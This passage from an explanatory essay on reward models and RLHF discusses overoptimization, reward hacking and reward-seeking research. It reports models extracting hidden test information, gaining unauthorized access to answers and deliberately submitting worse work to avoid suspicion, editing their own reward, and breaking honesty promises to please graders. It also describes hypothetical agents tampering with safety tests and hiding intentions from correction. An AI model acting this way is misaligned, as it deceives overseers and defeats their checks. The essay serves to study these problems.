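| Single score, helpfulness ratings only | 52% | 73% |
| Single score, harmlessness ratings only | 4% | 50% |
| Single score, all ratings | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13% | 66% |

The improvement comes from using the low end of the range, the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. Learning a range and then taking its average made results worse. The low end is a single number, so the method still produces a scalar reward, though a better one. It is unclear how much the method would help a developer who knows which ratings concerned harm, because that developer could train two reward models and combine them deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with these rewards.

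Other tests of such ranges have been less favorable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reward models that output an average and a spread performed about as well as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Drago and colleagues learn several rewards from raters who may call two options incomparable, which is harder than learning one reward. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats all the possible answers sensibly can have a convex loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, which would guarantee that training doesn't get stuck at a poor solution. Their method also requires knowing the number of objectives in advance.

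### Scores and written criticism

Comparisons and scores leave out the rater's reasons. In story-writing experiments, Ye and Benton trained a model against each of two graders that had learned from the same amount of data, one from scores alone and the other from full written judgments. Training against the scores-only grader stopped improving the stories within 200 steps and began to make them worse by the expert's standard. Updating that grader with new scores restored its agreement with the expert, but the model soon exploited it again. The grader that had learned from written judgments stayed reliable for 800 steps between updates.

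In a smaller version of the experiment, graders that learned from the written criticism alone did as well as graders that also saw the expert's final scores. Both achieved about 80% of the possible gain.

This is good evidence that written reasons help, but the feedback wasn't the only difference between the two graders. The scores-only grader predicted a number directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first, which may have made it harder to fool. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and the story writer trained on a single number in every case.

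### Whether to combine preferences at all

A defender of the single reward can say that a deployed chatbot has to combine its users' preferences somehow. It has to respond to the question about college, and leaving out the grants is as much a choice as mentioning them. If it can't tell its users apart, any policy favors some of them over others. Averaging is at least an explicit rule, and Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum for anyone who accepts its conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar result, in which the best single policy for several types of user maximizes their average reward under certain conditions.

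This supports using a scalar reward, but not necessarily the one that developers now use. In the 60:40 example, the fitted reward ranked A above B even though B had the higher average value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that finding the best policy may require knowing which rater, or which type of rater, gave each answer. Developers often lack this information, and they could start by recording it.

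Developers can also avoid some of the aggregation by giving the reward model more context. If the prompt includes a student's family income, one reward function can reward information about grants for some students and not for others. This is state augmentation again, with facts about the user in place of facts about the past. It reduces privacy and can lead to flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* warns that a reward model that scores an answer higher merely because it agrees with the user trains the language model to give in. Personal rewards also can't settle questions that affect other people, such as whether a chatbot should help someone write a threatening letter.

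In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, because a ranking of options leaves out the reasons and values behind it, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

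The college chatbot example shows the appeal of this view. A good school counselor tells students about financial aid even if most of them find it boring, because that is part of the job. On this view, high-income students' ratings are weak evidence about what the chatbot should do, no matter how a developer combines them.

People will also disagree about what a counselor or an assistant should do, so the proposal still requires settling disagreements. But in a negotiation they can explain their reasons and propose exceptions, which they can't do by choosing between two responses. Developers could still use scalar rewards by writing the agreed standards into a rubric and training the model on the resulting score.

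## Whether a trained model pursues its reward

Even if the reward hypothesis is true and some reward expresses exactly what a language model's developers want, training could still produce a model that does something else. The developers may write down a different reward, or the model may learn to pursue something other than the reward they wrote. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward through behavior its developers didn't want. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations.

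### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against an imperfect reward. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers replaced them with a large "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

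At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to 0 when d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

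Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. The penalty for drifting from the original model worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response with a proxy score 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average, so a higher proxy score still predicts a better response. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must have some other pattern, such as being larger for unusual responses.

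Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization. Correcting for response length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

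### How a small error grows

The formula for the best policy under RLHF shows how an error in the reward grows. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. An ordinary one has a true reward of 0, a helpful one has 1, and a flattering but wrong one has −1. The proxy reward is correct for the first two but is 2 for the flattering one. The reference model produces the ordinary response 89% of the time, the helpful one 10%, and the flattering one 1%.

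| Penalty β | Flattering responses | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 82% | 1.80 | −0.67 |

The proxy reward for one rare response is 3 points too high, which multiplies the response's odds by e^(3/β), a factor of about 20 when β is 1 and about 160,000 when β is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove in general that the loss of true reward depends on the exponential of the error divided by β, so the same error causes a far greater loss when the penalty β is lower.

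They also give an exact formula for how much reward the best policy π* gains over the reference model:

gain = β [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

It can be derived by averaging the expression for the reward behind direct preference optimization over each model's responses and subtracting one average from the other. The term with Z cancels, leaving the two KL divergences. An equivalent formula needs only samples from the reference model, and about a thousand per prompt were usually enough. A developer with a trusted measure of quality for those samples can therefore estimate, before training, whether a given proxy and penalty would do harm.

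How far a developer can safely push also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If K is the allowed KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

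Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Letting K grow much beyond log M adds risk but no benefit. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. The exact formula above also gives a square root for normally distributed rewards, so the two results are consistent.

A common remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using proxies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models n grows, provided that the models' errors average out to zero. That condition is demanding, because if the raters all liked flattery, every reward model trained on their judgments will overrate it, and averaging will not remove the error.

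### Reward hacking in current models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models exploit flaws in their rewards in practice. Models learn to write longer answers, agree with the user, make up reasoning for a guessed answer, exploit a judge's biases, or rewrite the tests meant to check their code. This can happen even when a program checks the answer, since a fabricated argument can still end in the right one.

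Sometimes simple arithmetic shows which behavior a reward favors. In the training setup of *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model gets 1 point for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. But if a grader accepts 60% of wrong answers on some topic, a model that knows nothing about it scores higher on average by bluffing.

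*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects recent cases of models cheating on tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

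### A theorem about catastrophe

Most known reward hacks have done little damage, and developers can usually fix the reward once they notice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when this would stop being true. A consequentialist objective, in their sense, judges only the outcome and not how the agent reached it. Their main theorem depends on several assumptions:

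- The developer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then finds the policy that maximizes this reward.
- The true value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- Maximizing an arbitrary reward would be much worse than acting at random. An untrained robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

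Under these assumptions, a safe reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the developer wants. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximizing an arbitrary reward, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is divided by p because any single safe outcome may be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

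Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary reward gives about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the reward needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but a rater who picks the better of two responses supplies at most one bit per comparison, so it would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be far larger.

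One example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The developer could forbid both actions, but there may be too many similar ones to list.

The weakest assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. Someone who knows that people dislike one blackout can guess that they will dislike the next. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, which is still much less than people manage. The text that language models learn from also contains a lot of information about what people value, so raters wouldn't have to supply all of it. The theorem is less convincing as an estimate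 of how much information a safe reward would need than as evidence that a fixed reward can become more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a little information about the developer's wishes can be enough to produce a useful agent if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. This fits Gao and colleagues' curve, in which moderate optimization helps and further optimization hurts.

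*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by the same researchers, points out that bad rewards often come from people mixing what they want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. The chess reward for capturing pieces is an example.

The catastrophe theorem applies to an agent that maximizes its reward. Developers typically train a language model for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters, and such a model might not be maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a model is safe.

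### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent will not generally pursue its reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened computations that pursue it.

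The idea that reward serves during training only as a signal for changing the network is close to Thorndike's law of effect. It is also compatible with the reward hypothesis, because a reward function used this way can still rank policies exactly as the developer does.

One reply is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't pursue that as their main goal. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only when trash goes into the can, it does just as well in training by pursuing clean floors as by pursuing reward.

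The theorems that Q-learning finds the best policy don't show that a trained model will pursue its reward either, because they require the agent to try every action often enough. Similarly, a person who never tries an addictive drug doesn't learn to crave it, however rewarding it would be.

In some experiments, agents have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was at the right end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" both earned it in the training levels.

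### Agents that do pursue reward

Turner's 2022 argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, such as the PPO algorithm used in RLHF. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that plan.

In the puddle grid, one agent has learned a table of moves that goes through the puddle. Another uses a map and the list of rewards to compute the best route before setting out. If someone raises the penalty for the puddle from 1 to 2, the planning agent immediately switches to the dry detour, while the agent with the table keeps walking through the puddle until more training changes its moves. Only the planning agent consults the rewards when choosing a route. Whether an agent pursues reward therefore depends on how it chooses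 its actions, and training it with reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

Language models raise a further difficulty for Turner's argument. The robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning starts. Turner has since accepted that training could strengthen such thoughts, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. But Turner distinguishes it from most observed reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended solution to its task without tampering with the reward itself. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

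### Models that reason about their graders

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers behaves the same as one that follows the grader. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of a model different beliefs about their graders by training them on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows the leadership, and the second if it follows the grader.

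The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in every case. The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The test forced a model to choose between completing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

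| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly followed the grader, and training had increased this tendency. Sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

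This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking in the sense of doing what a grader approves of. It doesn't show that the models value reward for its own sake, because a model might please its grader to protect some other aim, and the method can't distinguish the two. The results also come mostly from coding, where training had been intense, and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released.

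A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates reasoning that only mentions a grader from reasoning that gives the grader as a reason to act. But a model can take its grader into account without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of this inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training runs where the prompt didn't mention grading.

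Reward-seeking may be hard to remove by further training. If developers penalize a dishonest answer, a reward-seeking model can learn that this grader penalizes dishonesty and keep seeking reward. It then passes the developers' tests, but the tests don't show what it will do when it believes no grader is watching.

### Byrnes's critique of the Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn from measured consequences. A network would combine the measurements into a reward and adjust to the user's feedback. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan solves neither problem.

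If the reward for improving a user's fitness depends on steps and sleep, a capable agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker and drug the user. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit". Changing how much each signal counts doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

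Even a good reward might produce an agent that pursues something else. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that the pleasure would change what they want, so they act on their learned values over their brain's reward. An artificial agent could likewise act to protect aims that its programmers never intended.

Silver and Sutton argue that people would correct a bad reward early. On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that if a system began making too many paperclips, the system would detect people's distress and change its combination of signals. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes agrees that watching agents and then correcting them works today, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions.

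The possibility of correcting the reward matters because the theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't apply to one that keeps changing. They also list continued learning of preferences as a possible remedy. But Silver and Sutton still need to explain why an agent that benefits from a bad reward would let people change it.

Byrnes's prediction that such agents would be indifferent to people is less certain, because it assumes that nearly all of their behavior comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks current language models are safer because they take much of their behavior from human text, and an agent built on one might keep some of that behavior. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects reward hacking to get worse in future systems, partly because their rewards will be written in code rather than natural language. Developers already use language models to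 grade behavior against written rubrics, so future rewards need not be written in code, though an agent can exploit a language model grader too.

### What several rewards would change

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to three causes. Developers compress many values into a simple score, training optimizes hard for that score, and models and graders adapt to each other in ways that can preserve shared blind spots. A vector reward mainly addresses the compression. If a developer scores accuracy and friendliness separately, a rise in friendliness can't hide a fall in accuracy. But each score is still a proxy that a model can exploit. Silver and Sutton's plan already has a vector of signals, and Byrnes objects that every way of combining them is unsafe.

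An incomplete objective could help more if the agent departs from its usual behavior only when every reward function in a set scores the change as an improvement. In the example with three responses, suppose a second reward model correctly gives the flattering answer −1. Only one model then scores that answer above the ordinary one, so the agent has no reason to switch to it. Both models score the helpful answer above the ordinary one, so the agent can still improve. This protection fails if both models overrate flattery.

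Neither kind of objective has much effect on what a trained model comes to pursue. The agent that learned to run right would have done so even with ten rewards, if all of them had depended on reaching the coin. Moving the coin during training would have helped, because the agent would have learned from more varied situations. A model that has learned to please one grader can also learn to please a panel of graders. Developers would still have to train a model that actually defers to people, as Benavoli and colleagues' robot does.
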